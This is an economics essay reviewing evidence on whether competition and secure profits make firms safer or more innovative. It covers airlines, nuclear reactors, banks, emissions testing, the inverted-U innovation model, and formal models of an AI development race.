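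Rose therefore also examined incidents, meaning hazards that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines but more at large ones. However, incident counts depend partly on candour, and a careful airline may report more of what goes wrong. Comparing AI developers by the incidents they disclose has the same problem.

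The study's main weakness here is that it measures profit, not market structure. The United States ended economic regulation of its airlines in 1978, which let them compete on fares and routes, and Rose saw no increase in accident risk afterwards. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used a longer run of data and found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. Rose warns that her result on profit and safety is not evidence for or against deregulation, because one would also need to know how much deregulation changed profits. Her evidence does link higher profits to greater safety, but mostly for the airlines furthest from dominance.

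Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) explains that he started from Cyert and March's idea that managers judge results against a target. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, an accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, so accidents were most likely at airlines close to their targets.

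One explanation is that an airline just short of its profit target can reach it by cutting maintenance, while an airline far below the target can't and one well above it doesn't need to. Madsen and Rose agree about airlines that do unusually well, but not about those that do badly. Rose measured profit margins, whereas Madsen measured profits relative to a target, and a 3 percent margin can be above one airline's target and below another's. Madsen's result is a correlation, and outsiders seldom know managers' actual targets. If it carries over to AI, a developer that has nearly met a revenue goal may be more tempted to shorten its testing than one that is far behind.

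### Nuclear reactors in competitive electricity markets

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities ran American nuclear reactors and charged prices meant to cover their costs. Many states then deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

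Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. For example, if malfunctions fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of 0.2 a year. Hausman found that unplanned changes in power, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon.

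The reactors also ran more, which could have given more chances for something to go wrong. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Hausman's summary of the research.

Hausman's explanation is that the new owners lost more when a reactor stopped. A reactor costs little to keep running, and coal and gas plants largely determine the price of the electricity it sells. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, each sold for $30 more than it costs to produce. A safety problem that closes the reactor for a month then costs its owner $21.6 million in lost profit, plus repairs. A regulated utility can recover much of its costs from customers, so it has less reason to prevent the closure.

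Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis, using emergency shutdowns as the measure of safety. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was indistinguishable from zero when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a comment in the same journal. The evidence that competition improved safety is therefore disputed, but the replication doesn't support the original fear that competition would reduce safety either, although an estimate near zero doesn't rule out a small decline.

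A larger gap is that nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown, so Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small malfunctions are also less likely to have a catastrophe. She adds that an owner with limited liability won't pay for the full harm of a catastrophe, and that the incentive she describes depends on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant. She also doubts the result would hold for a plant about to close, since its owner has little future profit to protect.

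Competition and concentration also rose together in nuclear power. Before deregulation, most utilities owned only one or two reactors. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that the three largest companies afterward came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can move experienced staff and good practices among them. Hausman's comparison shows the combined effect of new owners, larger fleets and market prices, so advocates of competition and advocates of large firms can both cite it as support.

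### Valuable charters and cautious banks

Banking has the most developed theory of why secure profits might make a firm careful. A bank's charter value is what its owners expect to earn in future from its charter, or licence to operate, and they lose it if the bank fails.

Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn its owners $4 million. It can instead make risky loans that earn them $10 million nine times out of ten, but otherwise bankrupt the bank and cost the government's deposit insurer $60 million. On average, the risky loans earn the owners $9 million and cost the insurer $6 million, a net gain of only $3 million, so the safe loans are better for society. The owners will still choose the risky ones unless bankruptcy costs them enough.

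| Value of the charter | Owners' return from safe loans | Owners' average return from risky loans | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $4 million | $9 million − $8 million = $1 million | Safe |
| $30 million | $4 million | $9 million − $3 million = $6 million | Risky |

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this argument to explain why serious trouble in American banking began only in the early 1980s, even though deposit insurance already encouraged recklessness by charging every bank the same rate regardless of risk. Keeley argued that limits on competition had made bank charters valuable, and that new competition then eroded their value. The 1988 working paper describes Keeley's sample, 85 large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986.

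He measured charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. The ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that their lenders thought them safer. This evidence doesn't rule out that something else, such as good management, both raised a bank's market value and made it safer. The theory also assumes that someone other than the owners bears part of the loss when a bank fails. The same is true of an AI catastrophe, even without an insurance scheme.

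John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò made the opposite case in 2005. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) summarises their argument that competition lowers the interest rate on loans, which attracts safer borrowers and gives every borrower less reason to take risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100,000 for a year. It can choose a dependable project that returns $120,000 or a gamble that returns $123,000 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. At 5 percent interest, the business keeps $15,000 from the dependable project and an average of $14,400 from the gamble, so it chooses the dependable project. At 10 percent, it keeps $10,000 from the dependable project and an average of $10,400 from the gamble, so it gambles. The higher rate favours the gamble because the business doesn't pay the interest if it goes bankrupt. A bank with no rivals can charge higher rates,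 so it might be prudent itself and still push its borrowers towards riskier projects.

Boyd and De Nicolò's paper is theoretical and has no sample or estimate. It shows that falling charter values need not make banks riskier overall, but measuring the two effects requires data. It also has little bearing on AI, where a lower price might attract more users but would not obviously attract more careful ones.

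### Opening state borders to outside banks

Jiang and colleagues tested the two theories on 446 bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. After 1982 they gradually lifted these bans, often for a few neighbours at a time, until a federal law removed the rest in 1995. California, for example, admitted banks from Arizona and five other states in 1987 and from Nevada in 1989.

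Banks can open subsidiaries more easily close to home, so a bank in southern California faced a greater threat from Arizona's banks than a bank in northern California did. Jiang and colleagues used these distances to calculate each bank's exposure to newcomers every year. They could then compare banks in the same state and year, which removes the influence of the state's economy or politics.

Jiang and colleagues measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. They calculated that moving a bank from low exposure (the 25th percentile) to high exposure (the 75th) raised this volatility by 48 percent. Their equation uses logarithms, and an exact conversion of the same estimate gives about 62 percent. Average losses on a bank's worst trading days rose by a similar amount. Exposed banks also became less profitable, lost charter value, lent more to new customers and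 earned more from business other than lending. The version published in 2023 adds that these banks lost pricing power. These results fit Keeley's account better than Boyd and De Nicolò's.

Jiang and colleagues then tried two cruder measures of competition. The first was whether a state had admitted banks from anywhere else, and the second was the sum of squared shares of the state's banking assets, the same concentration index as in the four-firm AI market. Neither had a significant effect on risk. Banks became riskier when newcomers could enter, however concentrated the market was. The paper also cites a 1998 study by Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan, which found that removing barriers to entry made banking more concentrated, so a count of firms would have shown less competition just as the market was becoming more contestable.

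Share prices reflect investors' opinions of a bank, so they measure its risk only indirectly. Newcomers often entered a state by buying a local bank, so hopes of a takeover might explain some of the price movement, though less of it on the worst days. The sample also ends in 1995, long before the 2008 financial crisis. Other evidence conflicts with these results. Jayaratne and Strahan found that banks had fewer bad loans after deregulation, and a 2004 comparison of countries found that those with higher barriers to new banks were more likely to have a banking crisis. In both studies, it is hard to separate the effect of entry rules from other differences between places.

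### Vehicle tests that customers want to pass

Customers in aviation want more safety, but the owner of a polluting car would rather have a lenient inspector than an honest one, since the pollution mostly harms other people. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Stations with more rivals nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

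A hypothetical car inspection station earns $150 over the years from a loyal customer and faces an expected penalty of $40 for passing a car that should fail. If the nearest rival is far away and only 10 percent of customers leave when their cars fail, failing the car costs the station an expected $15, less than the penalty, so it fails the car. If a rival opens across the road and 50 percent leave, the expected cost rises to $75 and the station passes the car. Real stations had few other ways to attract customers because state rules restricted the price of a test.

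The main weaknesses are that areas with many stations may differ from others in ways researchers can't fully measure, and that a high pass rate does not prove misconduct at any particular station. But the evidence that customers left after failing is hard to explain without some pressure on stations to be lenient.

### Three conditions and how far AI meets them

Whether competition makes a firm more or less careful seems to depend on how much an accident would cost it, whether its customers want safety or leniency, and whether a regulator is monitoring it.

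| Industry | Cost of an accident or failure to the firm | What customers want | Regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | High, unless the firm is nearly bankrupt | Safety, but they can't judge it well | Close | Higher profits went with fewer accidents, mainly at small airlines |
| Nuclear plants | High when the plant sells at market prices | Cheap electricity from any plant | Can close the plant | No measurable harm from competition |
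| Banks | High only if the charter is valuable | Insured depositors hardly care | Limited by flat-rate insurance | Banks exposed to newcomers had more volatile share prices |
| Testing stations | Low | Leniency | Catches some misconduct | More cars passed near rivals |

Competition lowered what a bank's owners stood to lose and raised what a reactor's owners stood to lose, so it changed their incentives in opposite directions. This pattern comes from four industries, and no one tested it as a prediction in advance.

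The first condition holds partly for AI. A developer that earns a large margin on its model would lose heavily if a fault took the model offline, much as a reactor's owner does. A developer that sells below cost would lose little immediate profit. In a catastrophe, no company can lose more than it is worth, so a developer worth $10 billion has the same financial reason to prevent $50 billion of harm as to prevent $500 billion.

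The charter argument also needs adjusting for AI, because a bank keeps its charter mainly by not failing, while an AI developer may also have to keep up with its rivals. Suppose a developer's future profits are worth $100 billion. Releasing a model early carries a 1 percent risk of an accident that destroys the company, an expected loss of $1 billion. Waiting six months carries a 5 percent risk that a rival takes the whole business, an expected loss of $5 billion. If the future profits double, both expected losses double and the developer still rushes. Future profits therefore encourage caution only when the risk of losing them to a rival is smaller than the risk of losing them in an accident, which here means below 1 percent.

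The second condition varies with the kind of harm. Businesses like Tsoy's travel agencies want an accurate chatbot. Other users may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, some of which are dangerous. Customers can't compare developers on the risk of catastrophe, and airline passengers have similar trouble comparing airlines on safety, even though they are on the plane. Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, notes that safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. He blames market failures for the lack of difference in safety between mainstream airlines.

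The vehicle testing stations most closely resemble the outside companies that test AI models. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, a strict evaluator may lose business to a lenient one, so adding evaluators could weaken the tests. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to developers, or by checking a sample of the evaluators' results and punishing leniency.

AI differs most from these industries on the third condition. The FAA inspects airlines, and American companies need licences to build and operate reactors. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, finds that these licences began to take longer around 1970, when new regulatory requirements multiplied. No US federal agency licenses AI models before release. Hausman's reassuring result therefore applies poorly to AI, because the threat of forced closure gave reactor owners their incentive.

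### Careful operation and research into safety

All of these studies measure how carefully firms operated, through accidents, malfunctions, volatile share prices or pass rates, but not how much safety research they did. An airline that services its engines more often applies existing knowledge and doesn't produce a new method that other firms could use. The same is true of an AI developer that runs established tests for longer before a release.

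Rose's estimates suggest that a typical difference in profit margin mattered about as much for safety as one year of the industry's general progress. In one version of her model, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year for reasons common to all airlines, such as better aircraft, better air traffic control and changes in regulation. That adds up to a reduction of almost 90 percent over the 30 years she studied. Much of the new technology came from aircraft makers and public agencies, so differences in the airlines' own profits are weak evidence of what paid for it.

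## 2005 to 2020: The inverted-U between competition and innovation, and its retests

By the 1990s, several studies of British firms had found that innovation rose with competition. This contradicted most theories, which implied that competition discourages innovation by shrinking the inventor's reward. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued that both effects are real and that their balance depends on how much competition there already is. Innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, so its graph is an upside-down U. Scherer had found a similar pattern in American data in 1967, but nobody had a single model that produced it.

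### Matched firms and laggards

The model has many industries, each with two firms that make the same product. Each innovation cuts a firm's costs by a fixed proportion. An industry is matched if both firms have the same costs, and unmatched if one firm is an innovation ahead. This leader can undercut the laggard, so it takes all the sales and the laggard earns nothing. The leader can never get further ahead, because whenever it innovates again, the laggard copies the leader's previous method.

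Competition here means how little two matched firms can collude. If they collude fully, they split the profit a leader would earn, and if they cannot collude at all, they cut prices until neither makes a profit. Suppose a leader earns 10, a laggard earns 0, and matched firms earn 4 each under weak competition or 0 under strong competition.

| Firm that innovates | Gain under soft competition | Gain under fierce competition |
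|---|---|---|
| Matched firm, which becomes the leader | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Laggard, which catches up | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Leader, which the laggard then follows | 0 | 0 |

As in Arrow's comparison, the incentive to innovate is the profit after the innovation minus the profit before it. Fierce competition eliminates the 4 that a matched firm already earns, so the firm gains more by getting ahead. This stronger incentive for closely matched rivals is the escape-competition effect. A laggard earns no profit to begin with, and fierce competition eliminates the profit it would earn by catching up, which weakens its incentive. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect.

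The table counts only the immediate gain. Catching up also gives a laggard the chance to take the lead later, so it does some research even under fierce competition. To include this, let a firm choose a rate of success n per period, at a cost of n²/2. A laggard also catches up by copying, free of charge, at a rate of 1.5 per period. If firms ignore interest, a matched firm's best choice satisfies

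n²/2 + 1.5n = leader's profit − matched firm's profit

and a laggard's best rate, m, satisfies

m²/2 + (1.5 + n)m = matched firm's profit + n²/2.

The last term, n²/2, is what a matched firm's chance of taking the lead is worth after research costs. The two equations give these results:

| Profit of each matched firm | Matched firm's success rate | Laggard's success rate | Industries that are matched | Advances per industry per period |
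|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (full collusion) | 2.00 | 1.62 | 44 percent | 3.51 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 1.46 | 39 percent | 3.59 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 1.20 | 33 percent | 3.63 |
| 0 (price war) | 3.22 | 0.99 | 28 percent | 3.59 |

The curve is an inverted U because competition changes the mix of industries. When competition is weak, matched firms have little reason to break away and laggards have good reason to catch up, so many industries are matched at any one time. More competition then mostly encourages innovation. When competition is fierce, matched firms soon separate and laggards take longer to catch up, so most industries are unmatched and more competition mostly discourages laggards from innovating.

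The curve in this example bends only slightly. Total innovation, which includes laggards' copying, is almost the same when matched firms earn 4 as when they earn 0. The formulas imply that whenever the model produces an inverted U, the ends of the curve are no more than about 9 percent below the peak.

The inverted U also depends on how research works. In Correa's (2011) variant of the model, a firm that has just improved its position is more likely to succeed again. Laggards then have a strong reason to catch up even under fierce competition, so firms in most industries stay close to one another and innovation keeps rising with competition. This variant may fit AI development better than the original if what a team learns in building one AI model helps it build the next.

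### British industries, 1973 to 1994

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 companies in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange. They counted each company's United States patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They then averaged the data by industry and year, which gave 354 observations.

They measured competition by profit margins rather than concentration, because many British firms sold abroad and shares of the British market would have been misleading. For each firm, they subtracted the cost of capital from operating profit and divided the result by sales. A firm with sales of £100 million, an operating profit of £12 million and capital costs of £8 million has a margin of 4 percent. The competition measure is 1 minus the industry's average margin, or 0.96 if every firm is like this one. The margin is close to rent as a share of sales,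 so the study bears more directly on the claim about secure profits than comparisons of market shares do.

Patents peaked at a competition measure of about 0.95, which was also the median, so about half the observations lay on each side. The fitted equation implies that an industry with rents of 10 percent of sales would produce 36 percent fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with rents of 1 percent would produce 31 percent fewer. The theory predicts a decline on both sides of the peak, but these drops are several times as large as its model can generate.

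Because innovation can itself change competition, Aghion and colleagues used changes in government policy as instruments, meaning outside events that alter competition without otherwise affecting innovation. Britain privatised companies in cars, steel and telecommunications during the 1980s. The competition authorities imposed remedies on industries such as brewing, and the European single market lowered trade barriers by different amounts in different industries. These changes came at different times, so the researchers could compare industries before and after each one. The curve hardly changed when they used these instruments.

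Two further predictions fitted the data. Productivity varied more between firms in more competitive industries, as expected if competition makes similarly productive firms diverge. In industries where firms had similar productivity, the curve was steeper and patenting was higher at every level of competition.

When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant, partly because few British firms had to report such spending before 1990. The evidence for the inverted U therefore comes mainly from patents. In a 2002 draft, they also predicted that pressure from debt may make firms innovate more, especially where competition is weak. That would support Jensen's case for taking spare cash away from managers.

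### The same data again

Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, reanalysed the British data to test whether the relationship changed when the United States created a new appeals court for patent cases in 1982. The court is widely credited with making patents easier to defend, and the British firms' patents in the data were American ones. Correa found that innovation rose with competition from 1973 to 1982 and had no relationship with it from 1983 to 1994. On this reading, the inverted U comes from combining the two periods. Splitting the sample leaves fewer observations in each period, which makes any curve harder to detect, but a relationship that changes with patent law is a poor basis for predictions about another industry.

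After Aghion and Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, the statistician Andrew Gelman reexamined the paper. One of his objections was that Aghion and colleagues had fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere, as in the studies of slack. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, Gelman (2025) instead used two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, so that the second line could rise, stay flat or fall. He found a probability above 99 percent that it fell.

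The result still depends on the assumption that every industry has a curve of the same shape. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), the blog post with the calculations, the bend is statistically significant only when the analysis allows for permanent differences between industries. Gelman was also puzzled that furniture makers appeared to have so many patents, and he doubts that weighted patent counts measure innovation well enough to support the paper's claim.

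### American data and a laboratory

In *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, Hashmi (2013) studied listed American manufacturers with similar measures. He used exchange rates as the instrument because a strong dollar makes imports cheaper, increasing competition for American firms. Innovation fell mildly as competition rose. Hashmi reconciled this with the British curve by changing the model and arguing that British firms were more closely matched than American ones, so competition discouraged more laggards in the United States.

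Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, found the opposite for American manufacturing over more than two decades. Both patents and productivity grew faster in more competitive industries. The two studies cover the same country, so a difference between Britain and America cannot explain the disagreement. They also rely partly on the same kind of evidence, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of sample, instruments and measures of competition.

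*Competition and Innovation in Automobile Markets* follows nine carmakers that sold in the United States between 1969 and 2012. A carmaker patented more when its own market share grew, which fits cost spreading, and when competition across the market increased, which fits the escape-competition effect. Both results can hold because a firm can gain market share while the market becomes more competitive.

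Laboratory experiments avoid many measurement problems because the experimenter sets the level of competition. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) had participants play firms that paid for a chance to move up one technological step. They varied competition by changing how much two players at the same level could earn. When competition was fiercer, players at the same level invested more and fewer pairs stayed level. Players who were behind invested less, especially when the game would soon end.

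The effect of the time limit agrees with the model's equations. Under fierce competition, a laggard's only reason to catch up is the chance to lead later, and a short game removes that chance. The experiments show that people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts, but not that real industries offer the same incentives, since the experimenters built the model's profits into the game.

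### Competition from Chinese imports

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports grew much faster in some products than in others. Economists could therefore compare firms that suddenly faced much more competition with firms that did not.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, followed firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. They used the removal of import quotas on particular products, which let in more Chinese goods for reasons unrelated to European firms' research. The firms most exposed to Chinese imports patented more, used more information technology and became more productive. Jobs also moved towards more advanced firms. Together these changes accounted for about 14 percent of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007. In a 2021 comment, Campbell and Mau argued that the patent result was not robust.

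In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) matched three decades of American patents with the companies that owned them. After adjusting for other differences in patenting trends between sectors, they found that patents fell in the sectors that faced more Chinese competition. Sales, profitability and research spending also fell at exposed firms. Patents fell more at firms that had initially been less profitable.

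The inverted U could fit both findings. European firms may have innovated to escape competition, while weaker American firms may have given up like the model's laggards. But this is weak evidence for the curve, because the curve allows competition to either raise or lower innovation. Such results test it only when someone establishes beforehand how closely matched the firms are or which side of the peak they are on. Low profitability is also only a rough sign of lagging technology, since an advanced firm can lose money in a price war.

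### Shapiro's three conditions

In a 2012 paper, Shapiro argued that Arrow and Schumpeter had each identified a condition that encourages innovation, and that neither condition is the same as having a particular number of firms.

Arrow's condition for innovation is contestability, and Schumpeter's is appropriability. Shapiro added a third, synergies, the gains from combining assets that are more useful together, such as one firm's laboratory and another's factories.

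The inverted-U model combines the first two conditions. When matched firms compete, one that gets ahead wins the whole market for as long as its lead lasts, so sales are contestable and appropriability is high. If matched firms are in a price war, a laggard that catches up earns no profit until it gets ahead.

This approach lets an official judge a merger without first determining the shape of the curve relating competition to innovation. In the four-firm AI market, suppose B and C each expect to win customers mainly from the other by improving their models. If B buys C, an improvement mostly moves customers from one part of the company to another, so B has less reason to make it. The merger could still help research if C has skilled researchers but no chips and B has idle chips. The sum of squared shares rises by the same amount in both cases, so it reveals neither effect.

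### Matched AI developers

AI developers with models of similar quality resemble the matched firms in the economic model, especially if they are cutting prices to win one another's customers. The escape-competition effect then gives each of them a strong reason to do research. If they also copy one another's methods quickly, total research might stay high even under intense competition. In the example, innovation peaks at a matched profit of about 2.2 when the copying rate is 1.5, and about 3.9 when the rate is 1, so an industry that copies quickly can take more competition before innovation falls.

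The model gives no reason to expect that this research will make AI systems safer for people who are not customers. Its only innovation lowers a firm's costs, its only reward is profit, and it has no term for harm to outsiders. A matched developer would pursue whatever puts it ahead with buyers. That could be a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, in which case competition would encourage reliability research, but it could just as well be a more capable model released after less testing.

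Fierce competition may even make catastrophe prevention more expensive. Suppose a developer's safety and product teams share chips, and a safety experiment uses chips that would have raised the developer's success rate by 0.1 per period. By the formulas, a matched firm that gives up that chance loses about 0.23 when matched firms earn 4 and about 0.32, or roughly 40 percent more, when they earn 0. The experiment earns the firm nothing in either case. Total research can therefore rise while safety research falls.

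The effect on laggards is hard to judge, because a discouraged laggard does less research, which might reduce the shared hazard, but the model leaves out the possibility that a laggard skips precautions to catch up at lower cost. The leader in the model does no research because any advance is copied at once. A real leader that expects to extend its lead would probably keep doing research, and the model includes no mechanism that would lead a firm that stops to spend the saved time on safety.

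The evidence also does not distinguish long-term research from short-term research. Every step in the model takes the same kind of effort, and the main estimates compare patents with competition in the same year. Aghion and colleagues found the same shape in five-year averages, which allow for some delay between research and patents but do not separate a ten-year programme from a series of quick improvements.

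Commentators already apply the curve to AI. A column in The Sling, a competition policy publication, uses it to argue that monopoly can stifle innovation, and imagines a search monopolist that favours its own AI tool over independent ones. The British data are a weak guide to such a firm, because no industry in the sample had average rents above about 13 percent of sales and a monopolist's margins could be much higher. The curve also doesn't cover an AI developer that sells below cost, since its competition measure would be greater than 1.

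## 2013 to 2025: The first formal models of an AI race

Unlike the inverted-U model, the first formal models of AI development include a possible catastrophe but no market with customers and profits. They describe a winner-takes-all race, in which the first team to build a very powerful system gets the whole prize.

### Capability minus caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later ones build on. It first circulated as an Oxford technical report and was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

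The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.2 and has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In a market, enmity would be high if the winner took every customer and low if the losers kept a good business.

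Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own, in three settings.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, two teams choose complete safety and four teams choose 0.5. The cut improves a team's chances equally in both cases, but each of four teams wins a quarter of the time instead of half, so it bears the added risk half as often.

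If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take most of the risks.

If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, e. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the second team doesn't try to win. It would try if the leader chose a safety level above 0.4.

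The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 50 percent | 68 percent | 61 percent |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 percent | 4.7 percent | 12 percent |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 percent | 3.1 percent | 22 percent |
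| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 percent | 8.3 percent | 23 percent |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 percent | 20 percent | 39 percent |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is in the fourth row, where each team knows only its own capability, capability matters a lot and enmity is moderate. The best of four teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it has less need to cut corners.

The race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. When capability matters a lot, learning about rivals adds danger because even a very capable leader skimps on safety if it sees a close rival. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate, the danger is greater if teams know only their own capability than if they know everyone's, because a leader that sees its rivals are far behind can be careful.

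Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But by their own formula, when capabilities are public, a merger can raise or lower safety depending on who merges. Suppose enmity is 1 and the two best developers have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.5. If the second developer buys a smaller one and its capability rises to 1.9, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1. If the leader buys the smaller developer instead and its capability rises to 2.4, its safety level rises to 0.9.

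The model leaves out most features of a market. It has no customers or profits, only a single prize that is won once. Nobody pays for research, and a team cannot buy capability. Safety in the model means holding back rather than discovering a better method. A lone team would choose complete safety, but only because caution does nothing except slow it down, and a disaster would destroy everything it hoped to win. A real monopolist would have to spend money on caution that mostly protects outsiders. The model therefore supports the link between fewer rivals and less hurry, but it can't be used to test whether rents or patience lead to safety research. Economists began adding market structure to such models in 2026.

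### When caution pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, start from the ordinary reasons companies make safe products. Customers pay more for safe products and avoid firms with bad reputations, courts make firms compensate victims, and regulators impose fines or ban products. They point out that drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet generally don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that law, regulation and customers have already made safety failures expensive.

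They judge that these incentives are weaker in AI because customers lack information, third parties are harmed, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. Developers and regulators may not be able to assess a complex model either. Competition can then make each firm invest less in safety than it would like, even if all of them would prefer to be careful together.

Askell and colleagues give five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely:

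- high trust, meaning that each firm expects the others to be careful
- shared upside, meaning that each firm gains a lot if all are careful
- low exposure, meaning that a firm loses little if it is careful and the others are not
- low advantage, meaning that a firm gains little by being careless while the others are careful
- shared downside, meaning that each firm does badly if all are careless

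For example, suppose two firms each earn 6 if both are careful and 3 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless firm earns 7. A firm that expects its rival to be careful with probability p earns 6p on average from care and 7p + 3(1 − p) from carelessness, which is more for every p. Suppose courts then make a careless firm pay 2 on average. Care now earns more whenever p is above one half. If the firms are so close that being the only careless one earns another 0.5, p has to be above two thirds. This fits Askell and colleagues' view that close frontrunners make cooperation harder.

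Their game has only two players. If one careless rival is enough to spoil the agreement, and each rival is 80 percent likely to be careful, a firm can count on the agreement 80 percent of the time with one rival, 51 percent with three, and 13 percent with nine. Having fewer firms would therefore make voluntary cooperation easier, though Askell and colleagues expect that a company able to keep out all future competitors would have weaker market incentives to be careful.

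They also admit that they analyse a pessimistic case, in which being first is a large advantage. Companies that enter a market late can often copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these benefits usually outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, developers have less reason to hurry, however many there are.

Askell and colleagues compare two schemes through which industries have policed themselves, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors for their owners. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme higher, perhaps because the government regulator monitors it and can punish plants that fall short.

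### Cheaper compute and the cost of safety

Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a fixed capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy it. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its performance divided by everybody's performance added together. Two equations describe what the compute produces:

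performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means nine chances in ten of avoiding one. B and A measure how productive the two kinds of research are, and β and α measure how fast each improves with more compute. The crucial term, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

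Jensen and colleagues found that when two identical developers compete, cheaper compute reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that α/β is 1, and cheaper compute leads each developer to double both of its budgets. When θ is 0.5, safety rises by 19 percent, and a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster becomes 91.5 percent. When θ is 1.5, safety falls by 16 percent, and the same 90 percent chance becomes 88 percent. The effect depends on the technology, and nobody knows θ for the most advanced AI systems.

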